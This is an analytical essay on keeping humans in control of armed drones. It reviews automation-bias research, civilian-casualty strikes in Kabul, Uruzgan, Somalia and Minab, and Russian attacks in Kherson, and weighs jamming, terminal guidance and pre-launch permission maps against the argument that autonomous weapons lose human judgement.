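Kahn and colleagues think training probably helps, but say they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in other ways, including their skill at the task, which could explain much of the result. In the practice round, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have resisted it because they were better at recognising aircraft, not because they understood AI better. If so, that would favour training supervisors to recognise civilians and vehicles for themselves. The earlier finding about people with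 a little knowledge of AI also gives reason to doubt that a short course on the technology would be enough.

The evidence for reducing the workload is better. In the MIT experiment, the same 12 people made significantly more wrong strikes when there were more unexpected events, so differences between individuals can't explain the result. The sample was small, though, and everyone supervised four drones throughout. Only the simulations of supervisor capacity directly address the number of drones. A commander could reasonably conclude that each supervisor should have fewer drones when the situation is changing quickly, but the research doesn't establish how many are safe.

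Displays that prompt operators to question the software are promising but largely untested for strikes. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the software's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that get people to verify a recommendation independently. For instance, a drone's control station could ask the operator to identify the people near a truck before it shows the software's label.

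Designers would have to test such displays on operators under pressure, because information meant to help can worsen performance. One display in the MIT experiment highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded. In the busy session, the people who used it performed worst, because they kept trying to rearrange future strikes and neglected the current ones. A label showing how reliable the software is could also mislead people. In the cadets' experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets who trusted it more gained nothing.

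Prompts also take time. An officer approving a list of targets at a desk can easily spare ten seconds to think, but during a 20-second dive the same pause would use up half the time left to stop the strike.

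## What human operators did when civilians were present

People who argue for keeping a person in control assume that this person will notice civilians and hold back. Mistakes in the experiments killed nobody, but investigations of real strikes cover military crews who had live video, a working link and, in some cases, hours to look at the target. Crews have sometimes noticed civilians and held back, but in the best-documented cases they missed the civilians or explained them away. Some pilots have attacked civilians on purpose.

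### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. A US strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attacker, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8.52 am on the day of the strike, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the cell associated with the group. Up to six Reaper drones were watching the compound that morning, according to a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021). The cell followed the car for the next eight hours.

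The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. He picked up a laptop, gave colleagues lifts and loaded water containers to take home. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses the military's documents to show how analysts interpreted his day. They thought a carefully loaded package contained explosives and an "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance. When someone shut the gate behind the car and someone ran in the courtyard, one official took both as signs of preparation for an attack. As far as the public accounts show, no software had recommended the car, so this was confirmation bias, fitting new evidence to an existing belief, rather than automation bias.

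The strike team tried to protect bystanders. They waited until the car had parked, expected the courtyard walls to shield people in the street, and set the Hellfire missile to explode inside the car. They believed only two men were there, one in the car and one beside it. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

The car reached the courtyard at 4.51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4.53. The team had watched the car for eight hours but had about two minutes to see who else was in the courtyard. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters that the strike was not rushed, and later in the same briefing said that his forces had been under "extreme time pressure". Both statements can be true, because the shortage of time affected the check for bystanders far more than the surveillance of the car.

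Evidence of the children reached the American side, or could have reached it, at four points:

| When | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes before launch | The video showed one child in the compound | Nobody noticed |
| During the missile's flight of about half a minute | Three children approached the car | The missile continued |
| Seconds before impact | The CIA warned that civilians, possibly children, were there | The warning came too late |
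| Two to three hours after impact | Analysts reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that three children had died | An officer told two senior commanders |

The first row comes from the official review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. His report remains classified, but he briefed reporters on it. He said the team "100% did not pick up on the child", according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that the child was not obvious and that "you have to be looking for it". Looking for children was part of the team's job, though it is plausible that a child glimpsed briefly on a crowded day was not obvious. Said recommended reviewing how strike teams check for civilians and adding a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

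Noticing the child might not have been enough to cancel the strike but, according to the NZ Herald, it would most likely have prompted the team at least to consider a more thorough assessment. There may have been time for one. A witness told investigators that, based on new intelligence, the attack was now expected the following day, although the team feared losing the car if they waited.

When the CIA warned that children might be present, the people who saw the danger were not the people firing. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand could not establish whether the military had told the intelligence agencies it was about to launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that even within the military, support teams could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat.

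A senior official quoted by The Washington Post gave the missile's flight time as half a minute. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to respond, as in the earlier worked example, someone who saw the children in the first 20 seconds could have diverted the missile. This assumes that the crew could steer the missile and that it could reach empty ground, but there may have been no empty ground within reach in a residential neighbourhood.

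Said found no violation of the law of war. The U.S. Department of Defense's published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Said also warned reporters not to generalise from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* treats that warning with some scepticism.

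In 2018, an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept (2023) obtained the military's investigation, which showed that analysts had missed the girl, whose presence should have made them stand down. After the first missile, they mistook the mother and daughter running from the vehicle for a single survivor and fired again. The analysts had disagreed about who was in the vehicle and felt under pressure to strike quickly, according to extracts published by 1619 Education. A rule to spare children cannot protect a child who goes undetected, whether a person or a program applies it.

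### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

In Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, the drone crew did see children. US special forces were operating near the village of Khod when three vehicles came down from the mountains. A Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, a gunship crew and the soldiers on the ground tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was hostile. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of what they said to each other.

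An Army helicopter, not the drone, attacked the vehicles after the Predator crew reported what they saw. The vehicles held more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12.

Early that morning, the travellers got out and prayed. The camera operator took this as proof that they were Taliban. "I mean, seriously, that's what they do," he said, in an extract published by Mother Jones (2011). Afghan civilians also pray, so seeing the travellers pray should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether they were Taliban.

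At 7.38 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and "two possible children" to the soldiers on the ground, who could not see the convoy. The soldiers asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator said the two looked more like adolescents, and the pilot agreed on "early teens", according to the extract in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011). The change of wording should have mattered little, because a boy of 13 travelling in a car is a civilian unless he is fighting, but it made the report less alarming to a commander who could not see the convoy himself.

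Major General Timothy McHale, who headed the investigation, found that the crew had led this commander to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The military's summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), adds that drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blames command posts for failing to pass on evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones.

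McHale credited the ground commander with patience for letting the situation develop for several hours before the attack. The extra time didn't help him, because each report he received had already gone through people who expected insurgents. A human was in the loop, but the commander, who had the authority to refuse the strike, depended on other people's descriptions, and the people watching the video did not pass on their doubts clearly enough for him to use them.

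By 9.10, after the attack, the crew were looking at survivors and saw women and children. In the exchange reproduced by the blog Dead Wild Roses (2015), a crew member recalled that the video analysts had earlier reported no women. This doesn't prove that the crew could have recognised the women before the attack, because survivors standing in the open are easier to identify than passengers in a vehicle. Even after the attack, the crew had trouble judging the age of a child they could see.

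### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It was a Tomahawk cruise missile, not a drone, according to The New York Times (2026). The case is still relevant to supervised drones because people chose and approved the target without catching the mistake.

The strike killed many children, but the exact toll is uncertain. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 dead, while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

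A US military investigation has made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, unnamed officials told several news organisations in March. They said officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that those data still marked the school as part of the military base next to it. The dawn approval of eight trucks in the earlier example has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

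In a more serious allegation that appeared in July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development software reportedly contained similar alerts. If the sources are right, this was close to the reverse of automation bias, because people chose to skip a check that the software had prompted.

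Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This is hard to dispute if the July allegation is true, because a building stays in place while someone looks for a newer photograph.

There is little evidence that AI played a role in the strike. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed people familiar with the use of AI in the Iran operations, so AI apparently had some part in the campaign. But the Post's sources attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and according to the preliminary findings, the cause was outdated data. An officer working from a paper file could have made the same mistake. Software may have helped to compile or rank the list, but the reported findings do not establish that it did.

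Watching the missile's approach at Minab would have helped only if somebody had looked at the building and doubted the target file. In Kabul, similarly, the team had live video and still believed the intelligence.

### Piloted drones in Kherson

American investigators concluded that the people responsible for the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes believed they were attacking enemies. United Nations investigators concluded that Russian drone units in Kherson, a province in southern Ukraine, were intentionally attacking civilians.

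The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks against civilians had begun in July 2024 and extended along more than 100 kilometres of the right bank of the Dnipro river. Its press release, reproduced in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians* (2025), describes the attacks as part of a coordinated state policy. They had killed roughly 150 civilians within a year, according to JURIST's *UN investigators* (2025). Operators mostly attacked people in the street or in vehicles and also targeted ambulances, according to Brovko and Kovalenko's *UN*.

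By October the Commission had found similar attacks over a wider area, more than 300 kilometres long, according to the United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). The Commission concluded in its full findings, *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population, because they had driven thousands of people from their homes. In many of the attacks, operators hit the same objects repeatedly and deliberately set them on fire. Units spread over a large area used the same methods under a central command.

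The Commission is an investigative body, and its conclusions are not convictions. Still, mistaken identity can hardly explain this pattern. Live video helped these pilots find and hit civilians, when it could have let them recognise a civilian and turn away.

The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia does not show whether a pilot with a live link would have turned the drone away. Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson are evidence that some Russian pilots would not have. Others may have refused to fly such missions or missed on purpose, but investigators who study impacts would be unlikely to find out. The power to abort a strike protects civilians only if the person who has it, or someone who can give that person orders, wants to spare them.

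### Strikes that crews called off

On 9 September 2015, a US-led coalition drone released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. A motorcycle carrying civilians then approached. The crew decided to "shift cold", which means redirecting a weapon in flight, and steered it into an empty field, according to the US Department of Defense, quoted in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*.

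This is a clear example of judgement during a strike. The civilians arrived after release, so no check before launch could have found them, and a weapon flying to a fixed aim point would have hit the checkpoint anyway. The children in Kabul also approached while the missile was in the air, but at Shaddadi the crew noticed in time and had an empty field nearby.

The Israeli footage from 2014 seems to show another case, and it also comes from the armed forces that carried out the strike. Unsurprisingly, few such cases are public, since a missile that lands in an empty field kills no one and leaves little for journalists to investigate.

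A crew that holds back before launch leaves even less evidence. If the operator at the farm sees a child beside the truck and waits, the only thing to record may be that the drone circled for longer than usual. If the truck then drives away, the unit may log a lost target without recording that the operator waited because of the child.

The U.S. Department of Defense study *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) describes a page on a classified network for sharing information about incidents and "near-incidents". The near-incidents may include strikes that crews stopped in time.

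These gaps make it impossible to estimate how often operators hold back. Suppose crews notice civilians before 100 planned strikes and call off 95 of them. If investigators publish reports on the five that went ahead, and the air force releases one video of a cancelled strike, the public record contains five strikes that were carried out and one that was called off. The record would be the same if crews had noticed civilians only six times and held back once.

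Failures also go unrecorded. The US military announced that the strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists", and three days after the Kabul strike the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted that Ahmadi was no threat only after Khan's newspaper, The New York Times, investigated. In a place without reporters, or surviving relatives who could reach them, the military might never have corrected its first account.

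### Comparing people with machines

Shaddadi shows that a person can sometimes still act once a weapon is in the air, but Kabul and Uruzgan show that a person with live video will not always see civilians and stop. An operator's presence makes restraint possible, but somebody still has to notice the civilians, describe them accurately to whoever can stop the strike, and want to stop it while there is time.

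These cases don't show whether an autonomous drone would have done better or worse. A drone programmed to attack white Corollas could have killed Ahmadi without anyone first misinterpreting his behaviour for eight hours. One programmed to abort whenever it detected a person would have spared his family if it had detected either man near the car, but it would also have spared a real bomber preparing an attack. In Uruzgan, software would not have had the crew's beliefs about men who pray, but somebody would still have had to program it to distinguish a convoy of insurgents from one of travellers.

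No fair comparison of supervised and autonomous drones exists. It would need both kinds to attack similar targets, in similar places, with equally good intelligence. It would also need a count of the strikes called off with each kind and of the civilians put in danger, including those who survived. Reports of autonomous attacks on people are few and partly disputed, and armies may use the two kinds of drone in different places. If piloted drones harmed civilians in three of every 100 strikes in towns, and autonomous ones in one of every 100 along an empty front, the difference might reflect only where the armies had sent them.

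## Jammed links and the case for deciding before launch

The American crews at Kabul, Uruzgan and Shaddadi flew against people who could do little to jam their drones, but in Ukraine both armies jam each other's drones every day. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war has made it unworkable for a person to approve every attack. To do so, an operator needs a link to the drone, time to decide and attention to spare, and he thinks the fighting has undermined all three.

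### Losing the link

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the operator's commands or the drone's video no longer get through. Russia has portable jammers that protect single vehicles and larger, generator-powered ones that cover much wider areas. CSIS describes a strip of jamming equipment about 60 kilometres wide along the border, which Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, and hills or buildings can block a signal even without jamming.

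There seems to be no reliable figure for how many drones jamming stops. RUSI, a London defence think tank, calls short-range jammers "now ubiquitous" on Russian vehicles and fighting positions, in a report quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*. Ukrainian officers claim that their own Lima system neutralises between 70 and 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones in its area, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* notes that nobody has independently verified this. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, however, finds that jamming control signals has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, and that the video signal is more vulnerable.

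If the video fails first, the pilot may still be able to send an abort command but can't see enough to judge whether to send it. An army could tell pilots to turn away whenever the video fails, but that would mean giving up many attacks.

Supervising a drone also puts its operator in danger. Most pilots of small drones have to stay fairly close to the front, and *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces systematically search for them and attack them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. A drone without a control link can't reveal its operator's position. For a commander who has lost most of a drone unit, this may be a better reason to want autonomy than an improved hit rate.

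### What terminal guidance gains

With terminal guidance, a drone can finish an attack after its link to the operator fails, but the figures for how much this helps come from soldiers and manufacturers rather than controlled trials.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | 10–15% of most small-drone missions succeed; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
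| CSIS, from its interviews | Around 10–20% | Around 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law, a manufacturer, cited by Hindustan Times | No figure | Two to five times the hit rate |

CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, although its own ranges give 3.5 to eight. Some of the gain probably has little to do with jamming. A skilled pilot who already succeeds in 30 to 50 per cent of missions would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7, so the software partly makes up for a lack of skill. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. The figures don't show how often a pilot marked the wrong vehicle.

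Even so, the military argument is strong. If one drone in eight hits its target, a unit needs eight drones on average to hit one truck. If three in four hit, it needs between one and two. CSIS was likewise told that one or two drones can now often do what used to take eight or nine. The equipment is also cheap. The Fourth Law's module starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, according to Hindustan Times.

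In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it ordered that year. By September 2026 its units were using more than 70 systems based on AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to the country's Ministry of Defence. The ministry also claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since January, but this is hard to interpret because it gave no starting number.

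Rozouvan (2026) gives one of the few absolute figures in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. That is more than the number of AI-enhanced drones Ukraine set out to buy in 2024. The Hornet can fly over 200 kilometres, and its software can find, track and attack a target by itself. It is unclear how often a person confirmed the target first.

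Russia, too, has fitted its jet-powered Geran-4 drones with software that recognises and follows targets, according to a Ukrainian air force colonel quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. In late September 2026, a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. The colonel's account doesn't establish whether software or a person picked the locomotive.

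Neither side has given up human control everywhere, though. CSIS reports that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries, mostly steer the last stretch by hand. One operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. A Russian security source quoted by Rozouvan said that some of the Ukrainian drones aimed at high-value targets were still under active control. Armies can apparently keep a link over great distances when they consider the target important enough. Jamming makes supervision difficult and sometimes impossible, but in other cases an army has decided that the target doesn't justify the effort.

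### Too little time, too many targets

Signal delay is a good reason to automate steering, but it doesn't show that software should choose the target. Ukrainian pilots work with a delay of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 30 to 45 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers by the picture is aiming at a place the truck has left. With automated steering, the pilot can still choose the truck and, if the link holds, call off the attack. In a test described by WhoWhatWhy, an operator aborted a self-guided dive just before impact.

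The argument about attention depends on how many people an army assigns to the job. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video for enemy equipment, can flag up to 12,000 objects a week, according to The Cipher Brief. At one minute each, checking them all would take 200 hours, or a working week for five people. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people. A large army could find 50 analysts, but front-line Ukrainian units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Targets also arrive in bursts, and may have moved by the time an analyst checks them.

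The number of strikes is even larger. UA.NEWS's *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives official figures of over three million drone missions against enemy targets between March and the end of September, or roughly 14,000 a day. Many of those drones presumably had a pilot each, so the total doesn't show that the pilots were overloaded. Operators would be overloaded if Ukraine carried out its plan to have fewer of them supervise more aircraft, but that would be partly the army's own choice.

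Carey argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because an operator who approves targets in seconds is merely signing off on the machine's decision. He is right that a worthless approval can do harm, since commanders may take more risks if they believe somebody is checking. But many approvals given in less than ideal conditions still have some value. For example, a pilot who looks at a truck for five seconds before lock-on can still notice that it is an ambulance.

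### Intercepting drones in the air

The case for less supervision is much better in air defence. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range explosive drones. In September 2026 Ukraine destroyed 2,722 of the older models and 1,935 jet-powered ones, about 155 a day, according to air force figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept* (2026). Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, already accounted for 30 per cent of Ukraine's air-defence kills in February, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026).

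Most interceptors still depend on a person at some point. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system whose operator selects the target and orders the attack, after which software does the rest. The ministry calls the process 95 per cent automated. DroneXL (2026) reports that the pilot's last act with an interceptor from SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, is to press a button. Such systems were still rare in June 2026. A New York Times report from that month, reproduced by JL (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, credited AI-driven systems with dozens of kills.

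Two other Ukrainian systems, ALITA and Octopus, differ in whether they need a person's approval to intercept a drone. ALITA, which its maker expected to finish in October 2026, is a battery of 64 interceptors on 16 launch platforms. The interceptors take off automatically when the system detects a threat, but one of the two people running the battery must give the final command, according to RBC-Ukraine. Octopus can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief defends this as supervised autonomy and argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents.

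Jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 kilometres per hour, according to UA.NEWS's *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026), and ALITA's interceptors fly at up to 450. If the interceptor has to chase the drone from behind, a ten-second wait for approval lets the drone fly another 1.1 kilometres. The interceptor then needs 80 seconds at top speed to close that gap, during which the drone covers almost nine kilometres more.

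Operators may also be unable to approve every interception when many drones arrive at once. In a hypothetical attack, 30 drones come within range over five minutes, and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. ALITA's two operators could approve up to 40 in that time, enough for a human decision on every drone. If the same 30 drones arrived within two minutes, the operators could approve only 16. A crew could keep ALITA's approval rule for ordinary nights and switch to an arrangement like Octopus's when drones arrive too quickly, though somebody would have to decide when to switch back.

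A mistaken interception usually does less harm than a mistaken ground attack because a Shahed has nobody on board. Wreckage can still kill people below, but so can a Shahed that gets through. This reasoning fails when crewed aircraft are also flying, as they were when Patriot missiles shot down friendly jets in 2003. ALITA's maker also intends it for use against helicopters, and operator approval is worth keeping for those targets even if it takes time.

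Attacks on ground targets are different in both respects. People drive trucks and gather around petrol stations, and the army truck at the farm may still be there in ten minutes. Some ground targets are more like the Shahed, such as a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. But success with interceptors is not evidence that drones should search the countryside for trucks without supervision.

### Deciding by program and map

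Carey wants to hold commanders responsible for decisions that they can still make slowly and with adequate information. One is the choice of program, which sets the types of target a drone may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do by itself. Commanders of warships with the Aegis system already work like this, choosing a set of rules for each expected threat and letting the system act within those rules.

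He thinks this isn't enough for small attack drones. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight. Each needs a different program, and nobody can switch programs by radio if the link is down.

He proposes loading a map onto the drone before launch. Commanders would divide the battlefield into areas, classify the risk in each and set a time-limited ceiling on what drones may do there by themselves. In an area with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone certified for the task could attack a defined type of target without human approval. Near a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could attack without approval, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or at a set time. When the permitted period ended, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until somebody loaded new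 permissions.

Armies already use similar tools, such as the kill box, an area on a map where commanders turn permission to attack on and off by time. Carey's version would also leave a record of who classified an area, when, and for how long. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to reconstruct the operators' instructions from wreckage. If the army had kept such a record honestly and handed it over, they could have asked why somebody had cleared a petrol station for attack.

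The plan works only if the drone can tell which area it is in. Without satellite navigation, its estimate of its position gradually drifts. If the estimate could be wrong by 500 metres, a drone in a square area two kilometres wide would have to stay 500 metres from every edge to be sure of staying inside. That leaves a square one kilometre wide, a quarter of the area. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that some Ukrainian drones reduce the error by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures. Carey would bar a drone from acting alone wherever its possible error was too large.

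Getting the classification right is harder. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a "kill zone" about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, where movement is close to suicidal. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was only 14 kilometres from the front, in a city where people were still buying petrol. An officer who marked the whole zone as low-risk would have included the city. Carey acknowledges that the main task is to classify areas correctly and keep the classifications accurate as the battle moves.

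### Instructions for a time when nobody can decide

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) adapts a related idea from medicine, the advance care directive, which records the treatments a patient wants if they later become unable to decide. Under the proposed "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a weapon's actions for periods when no person could follow events, either because they happened too fast or because they happened too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

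Before signing, commanders would have to use simulations, exercises and trials to learn how the system behaves. A simulator could slow a rapid engagement so they could examine each decision, or compress weeks of uneventful patrol into an hour. Carey's map records what an officer believed about a place, and Devitt's preparation would add some assurance that the officer understood the weapon.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient who signs a directive accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the people under a drone have not consented. A doctor can also notice when something happens that the patient never imagined and ask the family, but a drone that has lost its link cannot ask anyone. Devitt offers a method for drawing up such directives but does not list what they should permit, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal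 concerns.

### A family enters an empty area

At noon, a reconnaissance drone finds nobody around a farm. An officer classes the surrounding two-kilometre square as empty until two o'clock and allows drones to attack army lorries there without further human approval. At one o'clock, a displaced family arrives in an old army lorry they bought years ago and parks behind the barn. At half past one, a drone with no link to an operator arrives, and its software matches the lorry to the target profile.

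| Safeguard | Does it work without a link? | Does it protect the family? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the area | Yes, apart from errors in the drone's position | No, they are inside it |
| Two-hour limit | Yes, the drone has a clock | No, it ends half an hour too late |
| Target profile | Yes | Not in this lorry; probably in a small car |
| Rule to abort near people | Yes | Only if the camera shows them clearly enough |
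| New classification of the area | Only for drones not yet launched | From later drones, but not this one |
| Supervisor's veto | No | No |
| Record of the officer's decision | Yes, at headquarters | No, but it helps investigators |

Most of the safeguards work as designed, but the drone may still kill the family. The officer's judgement was sound at noon, but the family's arrival has made it out of date, and the boundary, the clock and the target profile cannot detect that change. Only the rule about people takes their arrival into account, and it may fail if they are asleep in the lorry.

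Suppose a soldier sees the family at ten past one and tells the officer, who immediately cancels the permission. A drone launched at twenty past one would carry the new map and not attack the lorry. One launched at one o'clock and still circling would carry the old map until it landed, crashed or attacked. Without a link, the classification can never be newer than the launch, and a loitering munition that searches for an hour may be acting on a map an hour old.

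### What it costs to keep more control

Shorter time limits would reduce the danger to the family. If families enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives during a two-hour permission is about 18 per cent. During a 20-minute permission it is about 3 per cent. But an officer responsible for 40 such areas would then have to renew a permission every 30 seconds instead of every three minutes, and each renewal would be useful only if it included a fresh look at the ground. Headquarters would then have the same shortage of attention that Carey hopes to escape.

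Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying areas as the situation changes, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people made the final decision. But an officer who approves a map every 30 seconds could fall into the same habit as one who approves targets that quickly. The time limit on permission to attack also has to be longer than the flight, or the permission will expire before the drone arrives.

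**Fibre-optic drones** trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so jamming doesn't affect them. The Atlantic Council says they have a very clear picture and a range of over 30 kilometres. They are the best of the alternatives for supervision, because the pilot can watch and turn the drone away almost until impact. Human control is therefore still possible at short range despite jamming.

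The cable's drawbacks are weight, supply and distance. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and that most Ukrainian units use these drones at ranges of 15 to 25 kilometres. One Ukrainian officer quoted in the article estimated that they made up no more than 15 per cent of drones along the front. Another said that direct state supply met up to about a third of his unit's needs. Soldiers complained of defective spools, and a cut cable leaves the drone useless, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* notes. Drones on a cable of this length could not replace the Hornet, which flies more than 200 kilometres. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so the cable does not save attention.

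**Breaking off when the link is lost** means the attack stops if the supervisor can no longer object, so silence prevents a strike, as it does in a human-in-the-loop system. But the enemy can then protect a target by jamming the drone. Suppose 100 drones lock on to trucks, jamming cuts the link to 70 of them, and three in four drones that complete their attack hit. The army would score 75 hits without the rule, but only 22 or 23 with it. To score 75 hits under the rule, it would need to send about 333 drones.

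An exception for the last three seconds of flight would give up little oversight, because few supervisors could react in that time. It would hardly help the army, though, because a drone flying at 25 metres per second comes within range of a portable jammer eight to twelve seconds before impact. Some drones could survive a lost link and try again. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the maker of one Ukrainian-tested model says the drone can return home or fly on when it loses satellite navigation. A similar response to a lost operator link seems feasible, but many attack drones don't carry enough power for the return flight.

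An army could limit this disadvantage by using Carey's map to decide where the rule applies. Drones that lost the link would break off in towns and on busy roads, and continue over open ground that somebody had recently checked. This is probably the best compromise for an army that can't keep its links open, although it would give the enemy a reason to park trucks and jammers next to houses. It would not save the family behind the barn, because the officer had classed their area as empty.

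## The argument from lost judgement, premise by premise

The officer who classed the area around the farm as empty made a sound decision at noon, but by half past one that decision could kill a family. Critics of autonomous weapons regard such cases as a consequence of how these weapons work, rather than as bad luck. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a strike is justified depends on the facts at impact.
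2. Those facts can change after launch in ways that no list made in advance will cover.
3. Recognising and weighing such changes takes human judgement.
4. A pre-programmed engagement leaves no place for that judgement.

If all four premises are true, some pre-programmed strikes will go ahead that a person would rightly have stopped. They don't establish how often this happens, or whether people would have made other mistakes instead. A critic who wants a ban therefore also needs either evidence that autonomous weapons do worse overall or a principle that a person must decide no matter how well the weapons do.

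The parts of the argument come mainly from four authors, none of whom sets it out in exactly this form. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, supplied the first premise in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. A target's value determines how much civilian harm an attacker may accept, and Heyns points out that this value changes constantly during a conflict. For example, a bridge may be very valuable while an army is retreating across it but lose most of that value by the next morning.

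The second premise is clearest in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), Lucy Suchman's briefing for the UN talks in Geneva. Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied people and intelligent machines for over three decades, argues that nobody can know the precise conditions of combat in advance, partly because opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

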